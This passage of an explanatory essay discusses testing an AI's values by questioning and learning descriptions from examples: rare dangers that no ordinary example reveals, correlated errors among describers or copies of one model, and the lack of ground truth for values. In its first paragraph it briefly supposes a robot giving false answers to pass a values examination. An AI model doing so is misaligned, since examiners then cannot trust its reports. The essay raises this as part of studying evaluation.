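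Language models meet few of these conditions. Nobody can read a list of weights for honesty and kindness out of one, and its answers about its values may not match its behaviour. The proofs also assume that the examiner gets true answers, but a robot that wanted to pass could give false ones. For such systems, the approach is more useful as advice on choosing questions. An examiner should ask about cases where a wrong set of values would lead to a different choice, because the examiner learns nothing from questions that every candidate answers correctly, however many there are.

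### Mistakes that no example reveals

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a learner with a doubtful description soon found out from examples whether it applied. This check is missing for rare dangers. Suppose two versions of a description are both right about every ordinary case, but one is wrong about a disaster that has never occurred. Each ordinary example is equally likely under either version, so it doesn't change the odds between them. If there is a 10% chance that we have the wrong version, it is still 10% after a million ordinary examples.

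A long record of success may still make people more confident, and this is partly reasonable. A guide who has been right about hundreds of common mushrooms is probably careful, and a careful guide is more likely to be right about a rare one. But the inference works only if identifying common and rare mushrooms takes the same abilities. The guide may know the common ones from experience but have learned about a rare, deadly one from a bad drawing.

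One safeguard is to ask several people for descriptions and look for disagreements. If each of two people has a 10% chance of overlooking a danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 1%. If they learned from the same textbook, that chance could be as high as 10%. Copies of one language model that check each other's work can share mistakes in the same way.

A developer can also check a description by working out what it implies in an imagined, unusual case and asking its author whether that is what they meant. This catches descriptions that fail to express what the author wants, but not mistakes in what the author believes. If a foraging guide wrote the description and is convinced that a deadly mushroom is safe, the guide will approve of a robot that picks it.

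Factual mistakes like this can be corrected, since a chemist can test the mushroom without eating it. *Value generalisation 2* argues that "there is no ground truth" of this kind to test against when the mistake is about what is worth wanting. People can only think harder about the case, discuss it and see whether their judgement holds up.

It also matters whether a danger is new to everyone or only to the learner. The novice has never seen anyone die from a mushroom, but other people have, and the guide's warning is based on those examples. When a danger is new to everyone, as some of the dangers of advanced AI may be, the people who describe it are guessing too. Caution, deference and a few firm prohibitions are then more valuable, because they can limit the damage from a mistaken description before anyone discovers the mistake.
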